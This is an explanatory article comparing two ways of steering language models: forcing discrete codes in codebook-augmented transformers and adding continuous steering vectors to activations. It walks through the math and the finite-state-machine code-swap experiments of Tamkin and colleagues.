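# Steering language models with discrete codes and with continuous steering vectors

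## What does it mean to steer a language model by changing its activations?

Steering a language model means changing what it writes while it runs, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model for each new purpose. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. Editing those numbers partway through the computation changes the result. For example, it can turn a restaurant review that would have been positive into a complaint. One method restricts the model to a fixed list of learned vectors, each either on or off, and switches chosen ones on. Another leaves the model as it is and adds a vector of adjustable size to the activations.

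### One prompt, followed through a model

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain how this works in the transformer, now the dominant design, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

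Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and suppose that each word is one token. The model first looks up a vector for each of the eight tokens. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in that model, 96 in the later GPT-3), and each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block, also known as a feed-forward block. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that at every position there is a running total:

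$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, and the other two terms are what the two blocks added. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because everything one layer passes to a later one goes through it and it does no processing itself.

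An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The vector at "is" initially contains no information about Dallas, so it can only get that information through a head.

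The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the update. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons in an MLP block as dimensions in the residual stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, with "Austin" scoring 5 and "Houston" scoring 3. Softmax would give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an edit somewhere in the network raised Houston's score by 3, the probabilities would become 27% and 73%, and the model would usually give the wrong city.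 All steering works through shifts like this in next-token probabilities, repeated for each token the model generates.

### Why a single neuron is a poor thing to adjust

Turning up a single neuron could cause such a shift if that neuron responded only to Houston, or only to complaints. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable property of the input, but most neurons in language models seem not to. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of them. GPT-4's limitations may explain part of this result, but many neurons clearly respond to several unrelated things.

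The leading explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers commonly picture each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network that uses those can represent more features than it has dimensions or neurons, but the features then interfere, because the presence of one looks like the weak presence of several others.

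*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at angles to each other. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature at strength 1 registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. A non-linear function that cuts off negative numbers removes the second pair, and a small negative offset removes the first, so one feature on its own comes through cleanly. Two or three at once would interfere with each other, but that seldom happens when features are rare.

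Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) studied a somewhat more realistic case in *Codebook Features*. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a finite state machine, a system that moves between 100 numbered states according to fixed rules. The model had, by their count, 128 neurons in each MLP layer, and it kept track of the 100 states and also of 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. The single neuron that best detected a given state had an average precision of 70.5%, which means the machine was in some other state nearly 30% of the time that neuron was active.

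This makes it hard to control a feature by changing a single neuron. Increasing the activation of a neuron that takes part in many features affects all of them, and the other neurons that carry the feature of interest stay unchanged. Both steering methods therefore work with whole vectors.

### Changing activations instead of words or weights

Intervening on activations means changing the vector at a chosen place in the network and letting the later layers compute from the changed version. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an intervention on a question much like the one above. When the company's Claude model was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, it first activated features for "Dallas is in Texas" and then connected them to a separate representation of Austin as the capital of Texas. The researchers swapped the Texas features for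 California ones, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step, which they could not have established by only observing the activations. The edit was also well aimed, because it changed the state while the model still answered with a state capital.

Prompting changes the input tokens. Finetuning changes the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, by further training on chosen examples, and the change then applies to every later prompt. Intervening on the activations changes neither the tokens nor the weights, so the model behaves as before once the researcher stops. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) presented the vectors in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* as an alternative to both prompt design and finetuning because the model they steered stayed frozen.

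To steer a model with discrete codes, researchers first finetune it to replace each activation at chosen places with the sum of a few learned vectors, called codes, from a fixed list called the codebook. They then force a code by replacing one or more of the codes the model selected with the code they want.

Researchers can steer a language model by adding a steering vector $v$ to its activations, without changing its weights, to make some attribute of the output, such as positive sentiment, more or less likely. They first multiply the vector by a strength coefficient $\alpha$, so an activation $a$ becomes $a + \alpha v$.

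Steering a model with forced codes requires finetuning it once, but switching from one code to another afterward needs no more training.

Codes are on-or-off because they come from vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose the list has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The vector (0.8, 0.3) lies 0.36 away from the first entry, 1.06 from the second and 1.82 from the third, so it becomes (1, 0). The vector (0.9, −0.2) also becomes (1, 0), and the difference between the two is lost. So does (0.3, 0.1), although it is much shorter, because the output cannot represent a weaker version of (1, 0). But the description is very compact, since nine bits are enough to identify any entry in a list of 512. Codebook models loosen this scheme somewhat, since they can select several entries and add them together, but each entry is still either in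 the sum or out of it.

### Where the two methods came from

Vector quantization is much older than either method. Engineers developed it for data compression, according to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the codebook work, and *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) traces its use in statistical models of sequences back to the 1980s. The direct ancestor of codes is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). In a VQ-VAE, one network (the encoder) turns an image or a recording into vectors, a lookup replaces each vector with the nearest of $K$ learned entries, and a second network (the decoder) rebuilds the input from those entries. Because the lookup is discontinuous, it has no gradient, the signal that tells training which way to adjust the weights. They therefore copied the gradient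 from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there. The trained model compressed images of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of entries, using about a forty-third of the bits, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurry. The aim was compact representation and generation, but one demonstration already resembled control. When the codes for a spoken sentence were held fixed and the speaker's identity was changed, the decoder produced the same words in another voice. Six years later, Tamkin and colleagues put this kind of lookup inside the layers of a language model.

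Steering vectors grew out of research into what a frozen language model could be made to produce. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, studied LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers later displaced. For each target sentence, they searched for a vector that would make the model reproduce the sentence when added to its hidden states at every step. With their largest model, they recovered nearly every token. Subramani (2026) reports in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, a retrospective on this work, that the same search also succeeded on random strings of up to 28 tokens, so a vector could store a short text outright. But real sentences were much easier to recover than random strings of similar length, which suggests that the vectors also drew on what the model had learned about language.

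In the 2022 paper, Subramani and colleagues moved to transformers and gave the vectors their name. In the smallest GPT-2, adding one vector at one middle layer, at the first step only, reproduced target sentences with a BLEU score above 99 (BLEU measures overlap in wording, and 100 is a perfect match). Vectors added at the embedding layer reached only 34, and vectors added just before the model's output scores reached only 7, even when added at every step. The researchers also subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones, and used the difference to change the sentiment of new sentences. As in this second use, a steering vector today usually represents an attribute rather than one exact sentence, but researchers mostly compute it directly from the model's activations.

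### Three standards of comparison

No published experiment appears to have tried forced codes and steering vectors on the same model, so a comparison has to combine measurements that different groups made on different models. It should cover how a user sets the strength of the intervention, how precise the intervention is, and what else changes in the output.

In sentiment experiments from 2022, Subramani and colleagues started from "the taste is excellent!" and added the vector towards negative sentiment at increasing strength. At coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0 nothing changed. At 1.5 the model produced "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it produced "the taste is unpleasant." The coefficient can take any value, but the output did not change smoothly with it, so a user would have had to try several values to find a good one. A code has no coefficient,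 so a user who wants a stronger or weaker effect has to get it in another way, for example by forcing codes in more or fewer layers.

Precision is how closely the vector matches the attribute it is supposed to represent. The sentiment vector came from 100 sentences of each kind, so it also includes any other difference between the two groups, perhaps in length or in the dishes mentioned. For a code, researchers can check the match by counting how many of the tokens where the code is on actually have the intended state or topic.

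Side effects are unintended changes in the output, such as the stuttering in the sentence about bitterness. Subramani and colleagues found that this kind of repetition was common at high strength. An imprecise vector will tend to cause side effects, but a precise one can too if it is added too strongly for the later layers to process properly. Codes add a complication because they require finetuning, which alters the model before any steering. Tamkin and colleagues describe the resulting loss of performance as modest, but it affects every prompt, whether or not anyone is steering.

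## How does a codebook model work, and how is a code forced?

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into the layers of a trained language model. Each codebook replaces the usual activation with the sum of a fixed number, k, of codes. A codebook model needs finetuning because the original transformer had no codebooks.

Tamkin and colleagues introduced the method in a 2023 preprint and published it in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The ICML abstract described the same bottleneck and the same kinds of experiment, but added one new result, that codes could steer the gender of pronouns as well as the topic of a text.

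### Where the codebooks sit

In an attention block, each head has its own codebook. The head produces a short vector, and a matrix called the output projection widens it to the size of the residual stream before the model adds it to the stream. The codebook acts on the short vector, just before the projection. In an MLP block, a single codebook acts on the finished update, just before the model adds it to the stream.

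Tamkin and colleagues did not apply codebooks to the residual stream itself, because an intact stream is important for training deep networks. The stream at each token is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding, the codes, and the ordinary updates from any blocks without a codebook.

The paper's largest model has 410 million parameters and 24 layers, with 16 heads in each layer and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. Putting a codebook on every head requires 384 codebooks, each handling vectors of 64 numbers. By default, each codebook has 10,000 codes, so a full search takes 3.84 million comparisons per token, which slows the model down.

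An MLP codebook is harder to train well than an attention codebook because one set of codes has to represent all 1,024 numbers. The MLP versions generally performed worse than the attention versions, and raising k brought diminishing returns. The researchers got better results when they split the MLP vector into 16 equal pieces and trained a smaller codebook on each. Each piece has 64 numbers, the same as a head's output, so width may have been much of the problem. But they also trained those codebooks with a learning rate ten times higher, which accounted for part of the gain.

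### From an activation to a sum of codes

Let $a$ be the activation and $c_1, \dots, c_C$ the codes in the codebook. The model computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

The similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The model selects the k codes with the highest similarity, and their sum replaces the activation. If $S$ is the set of selected codes, the output is

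$$y = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Suppose a toy codebook has three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 2. The activation is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Its similarity to (1, 0) is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and its similarity to (0, 1) is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Its similarity to (0.6, 0.8) is (0.72 + 1.28)/2 = 1, since they point in the same direction. The model selects (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) and outputs their sum, (0.6, 1.8).

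That output is not especially close to the activation, even though one of the codes matched its direction perfectly. The model always adds up exactly k codes at full size, so it cannot select (0.6, 0.8) alone or double it. (A real codebook model also applies layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, to the activation before the comparison. The example leaves this out.)

The output also changes in jumps. If the activation moves from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.3, 1.5), the model selects the same two codes and the output stays at (0.6, 1.8). If it then moves to (1.5, 1.3), (1, 0) replaces (0, 1) and the output jumps to (1.6, 0.8). Codebooks in later layers can therefore completely block a small change made earlier in the network. The change can still reach the final prediction directly through the residual stream.

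### How much information gets through

Tamkin and colleagues kept k small, typically under 1% of the codebook, and calculated how much information a codebook can pass on at one token. The answer depends only on how many different selections are possible. There are $\binom{C}{k}$ ways to choose k codes out of $C$ when order does not matter, so the limit in bits is

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil$$

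A single code chosen from 10,000 can carry at most 14 bits. Eight codes allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ selections, so they can carry at most 91 bits, and 100 codes can carry at most 804. An ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers takes up 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number, or 4,096 bits at a cruder 4 bits per number.

In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues say that codebooks reduce the information passed on by a factor of more than 100. That is right for a single codebook that replaces a whole 1,024-number vector with eight codes, where the factor is 180. But the 410-million-parameter model that they steered towards topics had a codebook on each attention head. Each head outputs 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits per number, and its codebook passes on up to 91 bits, so the reduction is about elevenfold. The reduction is the same for the whole attention block, whose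 16 heads can together pass on 1,456 bits. This restriction is still severe, and tighter than 4 bits per number, but much milder than a hundredfold reduction.

Real codebooks carry less information than these limits allow. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, a few codes were on extremely often and many were hardly ever on, which reduced the information they carried. Other codes never turned on. In a small model trained on the finite state machine with k = 1, the first MLP codebook used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, which can carry less than 4 bits, and no MLP codebook used more than 1,027. But models that started with fewer codes were less accurate, which suggests that the spare codes are of some use during training.

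### Training the codes and the model together

The finetuning minimises a loss with two parts. One is the language-modelling loss that the original model was trained on. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0.

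The other part is a reconstruction loss. The model selects codes by direction alone, so nothing in the selection keeps their lengths in check, and Tamkin and colleagues found that codes often grew during training and made it unstable. They therefore penalised the mean squared error (MSE) between the codebook's input $x$ and its output $\mathcal{C}(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(x),\ \text{stop-gradient}(x)\big)$$

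The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. Training could reduce the reconstruction error by moving the codes towards the activation or the activation towards the codes. The stop-gradient makes training treat $x$ as a constant, so it can reduce this error only by moving the codes. The researchers found this important for avoiding damage to the model's abilities. Without it, the earlier layers would be pushed to produce activations that are easy to reconstruct, whether or not they help predict text.

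In the toy codebook, the output (0.6, 1.8) differs from the activation (1.2, 1.6) by −0.6 in the first number and 0.2 in the second, a mean squared error of 0.2. One step of plain gradient descent on this error, with a step size of 0.1, adds (0.06, −0.02) to both selected codes. The code (0, 1) becomes (0.06, 0.98), and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.66, 0.78). Their sum becomes (0.72, 1.76), which lowers the error to 0.128. The code (1, 0) does not change because only selected codes receive a gradient.

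Training uses the straight-through estimator to carry gradients past the selection of codes. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same estimator for the VQ-VAE.

Freezing the original model and training only the codebooks would take less compute. Tamkin and colleagues tried this on three models with codebooks on the attention heads. In one version they trained the codebooks on the language-modelling loss, and in another on the reconstruction loss. They also trained the models and codebooks together from random weights. The table gives the accuracy in percent. For the two text models, this is how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token. For the finite state machine, it is how often the model moved to a permitted next state.

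| Model | Everything finetuned | Frozen model, language-modelling loss | Frozen model, reconstruction loss | Everything finetuned from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 57.9 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Finite state machine, 4 layers | 96.4 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| Wikipedia articles, 24 layers | 46.2 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 38.5 |

Freezing the model lowered performance by at least 6 percentage points in every case and by nearly 38 on the finite state machine. The researchers did not tune every version exhaustively, so these gaps may be overstated, but the pattern is consistent. Frozen models probably do worse because their later layers are still fitted to precise activations but receive rough substitutes, with new errors at every layer. When the whole model is trainable, the earlier layers can learn to produce activations that select useful codes, and the later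 layers can learn to work with sums of codes. But the researchers acknowledge that this training produces a new network, so a code might correspond to nothing in the original model.

### Finding a code worth forcing

Nobody assigns meanings to the codes during training, so a researcher has to work them out afterwards. Tamkin and colleagues do this by running the model over a large body of text and reading the passages where a given code turns on. If a code turns on mainly around words like "candle", "matches" and "lighters", it probably has to do with fire. In the Wikipedia model, one code in the fifteenth head of the fifth layer turned on for years in the 2000s, and one elsewhere in the model turned on for names beginning with B.

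Codes are easier to interpret than neurons because a code is either on or off. A neuron is active to some degree at nearly every token, so the researcher must decide how much activity counts. Even a neuron that looks interpretable at high activity may carry other information at low activity. A code contributes nothing to the output when the model does not select it, so a list of the tokens where it is on includes every token where it contributes.

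The list can still mislead a reader who looks only at each word and not at the sentence around it. In the children's stories model, a code associated with fighting could be on at "the" and off at "quarrel" right beside it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the model stores information at nearby tokens and fetches it later through attention. They could make sense of most codes in the one-layer model, but there were many in the larger models that they could not interpret.

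Even a convincing interpretation shows only that the code and the concept occur together, and the model might hardly use the code. Forcing the code tests whether the model uses it. If it does, the output should change as the interpretation predicts.

### Three ways to force a code

With k = 1, the only way to force a code is to swap the selected code for another and recompute everything after it. Tamkin and colleagues did this in the finite-state-machine model, replacing the code for one state with the code for another.

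When k is greater than 1, a code can be forced in two ways. One-code forcing replaces the selected code with the lowest similarity to the activation and keeps the other k − 1. All-codes forcing replaces every selected code, so the output is the sum of k copies of the forced code. Tamkin and colleagues tried both with k = 8 to steer the topic of a text. They forced the codes at every token of the prompt and every token the model generated.

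Forcing a code is a very small operation in practice. The software behind the online demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, stores the codes selected at each token as a list of numbers. To force a code, it overwrites the last number, or all of them, before the model looks up the vectors and adds them.

When a topic has several codes in the same head, all-codes forcing uses one of them, picked at random. One-code forcing replaces as many of the lowest-ranked codes as there are topic codes in that head, so its name can be misleading. For the topic of video games, Tamkin and colleagues forced 18 codes across four heads, replacing an average of 4.5 of the eight codes in each head.

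### What forcing adds to the activation

Tamkin and colleagues describe forcing as substituting codes, while researchers who use steering vectors describe their edits as additions. Either description is easy to convert into the other using the algebra below, which is not in the Tamkin paper but follows directly from the definition of the output $y$.

Write $c_*$ for the chosen code and $c_{\text{low}}$ for the selected code that it displaces. One-code forcing takes $c_{\text{low}}$ out of the sum and puts $c_*$ in, so the new output is

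$$y' = y + (c_* - c_{\text{low}})$$

All-codes forcing discards the old sum completely:

$$y' = k\,c_* = y + (k\,c_* - y)$$

In the toy example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) normally gives (0.6, 1.8). Suppose a researcher wants to force (1, 0).

| Operation | Codes in the sum | Output | Vector added to the normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.8) | (0, 0) |
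| One-code forcing | (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, −1) |
| All-codes forcing | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, −1.8) |

All-codes forcing outputs $k\,c_*$, which does not depend on the activation. The head therefore produces the same vector at every token of any text, and its output carries no information about the input. The k = 1 swap has the same effect, since there is only one code to replace. With k = 8 and a single topic code, one-code forcing leaves seven of the eight selected codes dependent on the input.

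This erasure affects only the heads where the researcher forces a code. When Tamkin and colleagues tested four topics on the Wikipedia model, all-codes forcing involved 4 to 11 of its 384 heads per topic. The other heads still processed the prompt, although those in later layers received a stream that the forced codes had already altered.

All-codes forcing also tends to make the output vector longer than usual. Eight codes of length 1 at right angles add up to a vector of length 2.8, but eight copies of one such code add up to a vector of length 8. The difference should be smaller in practice, because the codes a model selects all resemble the same activation and so are probably closer together. But k different codes of equal length cannot add up to a longer vector than k copies of one of them. The later layers may therefore receive a larger update from that head than they ever did in training.

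The effect of one-code forcing varies from token to token because the code it displaces varies, and sometimes it has no effect. If the activation in the toy example were (1.6, 1.2), the model would select (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) by itself, with (1, 0) ranked lower, so forcing (1, 0) would replace it with itself and leave the sum unchanged. If the activation were (2, 0), the code (1, 0) would rank first and (0.6, 0.8) second, so forcing (1, 0) would replace (0.6, 0.8) with a second copy of (1, 0), and the sum would be (2, 0). The software on Hugging Face does not check whether the chosen code is already selected, so both cases can occur in practice.

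When the edit happens in an attention head, the output projection carries it into the residual stream. The projection is a matrix multiplication, so it acts on the edit separately from the rest of the output. If $W$ is the head's part of the projection, one-code forcing adds $W(c_* - c_{\text{low}})$ to the residual stream. The chosen code contributes $W c_*$, which is the same at every token, like a steering vector. Forcing also subtracts the displaced code's contribution, $W c_{\text{low}}$, which depends on the text.

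The same software has a setting called "append", meant to add the chosen code to the sum without replacing anything. The output would be $y + c_*$, which is the formula for a steering vector with $v = c_*$ and a strength coefficient of 1. Tamkin and colleagues report no results for this setting, and the published file would stop with an error if anyone selected it, because another line tries to convert the setting to an integer.

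## What happens when a finite-state-machine code is forced?

Tamkin and colleagues studied a small model trained on sequences of digits from a finite-state machine, where they knew the machine's true state at every step. When they forced the code for a different state, the model predicted the next digit almost exactly as if the machine were in that state. They had to swap codes in several layers at once, because swapping them in just one layer had much less effect.

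### A machine with 100 states

A turnstile is a simple finite state machine. It is either locked or unlocked, a coin unlocks it, and a person pushing through locks it again.

The finite-state machine that generates the TokFSM dataset has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Tamkin and colleagues picked 10 successors at random for each state, and the machine moves to each of them with probability 0.1. Each sequence in the dataset is a run of 64 states.

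Each state takes up two tokens, one per digit. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, the path 42, 95, 12 becomes the tokens 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2. No token marks where one state ends and the next begins, so a 0 might be the end of state 40 or the start of state 05. To predict well, the model has to group the digits into states, learn 1,000 permitted transitions and write out the next state one digit at a time.

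With this machine, researchers know every feature a model ought to represent and exactly how its predictions should change if one feature were different, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Each state has ten successors. The sequences that Tamkin and colleagues print show four of them for state 40 (46, 59, 74 and 87) and five for state 59 (07, 22, 24, 61 and 64). If a model has just read 40 and a researcher forces the code for 59, the model should predict successors of 59, such as 07 or 22.

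### How well the models learned the machine

The models are transformers with four layers, four attention heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. In each layer, the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel on the same input. Tamkin and colleagues trained several versions for 20,000 steps, with 512 sequences per step. The last column of the table shows the share of transitions in model-generated sequences that the finite-state machine permits.

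| Where the codebooks are | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.18 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Attention heads and MLPs (the steered model) | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
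| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

A next-token accuracy of 46% is close to the best any model could achieve, because the machine moves at random. A state's ten successors begin with about seven different digits on average, so even a perfect model would guess the first digit correctly only about a quarter of the time. Once it knew the first digit, it would guess the second correctly about 69% of the time, which gives an average of roughly 47% across the two digits.

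The models differ much more clearly in their share of valid transitions. Random guessing would score 10%. About 1 in 31 transitions is invalid in the model without codebooks, compared with more than a third in the steered model. Adding codebooks only to the attention heads barely lowers the share of valid transitions, so the drop comes from restricting the MLPs to a single code each.

Larger values of k repair most of this damage, but they also loosen the restriction. An MLP update of 128 numbers takes 2,048 bits at 16 bits per number. By the formula for codebook capacity, a codebook can pass on at most 14 bits with k = 1 and 185 bits with k = 16. With k = 128, the limit is about 1,100 bits, over half of the original, so this model unsurprisingly performs almost as well as one without codebooks.

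The 63.65% figure probably understates how well the steered model did in the swap experiment. Choosing evenly among ten successors gives an unavoidable loss of ln 10, or 2.30, per state, which is about 1.15 per token. The steered model's loss is 0.12 per token higher, or 0.24 per state, so it must give permitted successors at least 79% of its probability on average (e^−0.24 ≈ 0.79) when it reads genuine sequences. It likely does worse in generation because it has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas the swap experiment tested single predictions.

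Even so, Tamkin and colleagues steered a model that was less accurate on the machine than an ordinary transformer of the same size. They don't report swaps for the more accurate models with larger k.

### State codes and state-plus-digit codes

The steered model's codes follow the order in which a model would have to work out the state. In MLP layer 0, the first of the four, codes turn on for individual digits, which explains why the model used so few of the codes in this codebook. Attention heads then bring in information from earlier tokens. In MLP layers 1, 2 and 3, Tamkin and colleagues found the two families of codes they later swapped.

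State codes turn on at the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in MLP layer 2 is on at the 0 of state 40. One sequence begins 74-05-13 (hyphens added to separate the states). The code is off at the 0 here, which follows a 4 but belongs to state 05. It is on later in the sequence, at the 0 in 88-40-59. The code therefore responds to the state and not just to a 0 that follows a 4.

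State-plus-digit codes turn on one token later, at the first digit of the next state. For example, one such code might turn on at the 3 when the previous state is 82. The model needs both the previous state and the first digit to choose the second digit.

Some codes don't correspond to a single state. Code 2527 in MLP layer 1 turns on at the 9 whenever the last three digits are 4, 8 and 9, whether they belong to 04-89 or to 48-90. Some codes in the attention heads turn on for all states that start with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, which have nothing else in common. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a later layer may use such a code to help identify the full state, or that the code may have no use. Other codes showed no pattern they could recognise.

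State codes detect states accurately on average, though several states sometimes share a code. Tamkin and colleagues then swapped the codes to test whether the model uses them.

### Swapping the codes for 40 and 59

Suppose the model's input ends in 88-40. At the final 0, the MLP layers select codes associated with state 40, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next digit. A researcher then leaves the input unchanged but replaces the state-40 codes at that token with codes that activate for state 59, and the model produces a new set of probabilities.

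With k = 1, each swapped MLP codebook outputs exactly the vector it would have output for state 59. The final vector at a token in this model is the token's embedding plus contributions from 20 codes, 16 in attention heads and four in MLP layers. After the swap, the embedding is still that of a 0, and heads in the early layers have still processed the digits of state 40. The swap can therefore work only if the model relies mainly on the MLP codes to make its prediction.

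To measure whether it worked, Tamkin and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two probability distributions. The definition in infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page of software documentation, starts from the average of the two distributions, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, and takes

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

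The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms in base 2, it is 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common.

In a simpler, hypothetical machine, state 40 leads to a next digit of 5 or 8 with equal probability, and state 59 leads to a 2 or a 5. The average distribution gives 0.25 to the 2, 0.5 to the 5 and 0.25 to the 8. For state 40, the 5 contributes nothing because its probability equals the average, and the 8 contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5. State 59 also totals 0.5 by symmetry, so their average, the JSD, is 0.5. Tamkin and colleagues rescaled their values so that the divergence before any swap is 1. The table applies the same rescaling to four possible outcomes of a swap from 40 to 59.

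| Outcome of the swap | Probability of 2 | Probability of 5 | Probability of 8 | JSD from state 59 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half of the wrong probability moves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| Four-fifths of it moves | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| All of it moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure falls faster than the error, so a low value does not rule out noticeable mistakes. At a rescaled value of 0.11, for example, a fifth of the misplaced probability is still on the wrong digit.

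### What the swaps did

Tamkin and colleagues averaged the divergence over 500 random state transitions. Swapping the state codes across the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to the target state. Swapping the state-plus-digit codes had a stronger effect, making the prediction almost identical to the one for the target.

This is strong evidence that the codes causally affect the model's behavior. The researchers chose the codes based on when they turned on, worked out from the machine's rules what should happen if they were swapped, and got that result. The model's low share of valid transitions does not undermine the finding, because the comparison is most likely with the same model's prediction for the target state. But forcing the code only makes the model behave as it normally would in state 59, including any mistakes it normally makes there.

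Swapping the code in just one MLP layer had a much smaller effect. The other layers presumably still indicated state 40, so the model received conflicting information. Forcing a state in this model therefore requires finding its code in each of several layers and changing those codes together.

Swapping the codes in all the attention heads also had a much smaller effect than swapping those in the MLP layers. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the model stores the state mainly across the MLP layers. But at this point in the sequence, the heads only need to fetch the first digit of the state, because the second digit is the current token. If the attention codes for state 59 are swapped in at the 0 of state 40, the later layers may receive a 5 from the heads and a 0 from the token, which together suggest state 50. This mismatch may partly explain the small effect.

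Tamkin and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that the network behaves "as if it is in a different state", but each swap tested only its prediction of the next digit. After a swap from 40 to 59, the model might write 2, the first digit of 22. It would then have to choose the second digit with 40 still in the text before it, and the state codes alone might not be enough to make it complete 22. The state-plus-digit swap tests that second step, but separately from the first.

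Natural language is also a much less favourable setting, because a topic or a tone only makes some words more likely, and several such features are present at once. The finite-state machine is always in exactly one state, which completely determines which digits can follow. Success on the machine shows that forcing a code can redirect a model when the code stands for something this decisive, but not how well the method works on ordinary text.

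The experiment also does not show that codes control a model better than steering vectors. Tamkin and colleagues argue that substituting a code is easier because the user does not have to try many strengths at each layer, but they did not test a steering vector on this task. In a k = 1 model, replacing the code for 40 with the code for 59 is the same edit as adding a steering vector equal to the second code minus the first.

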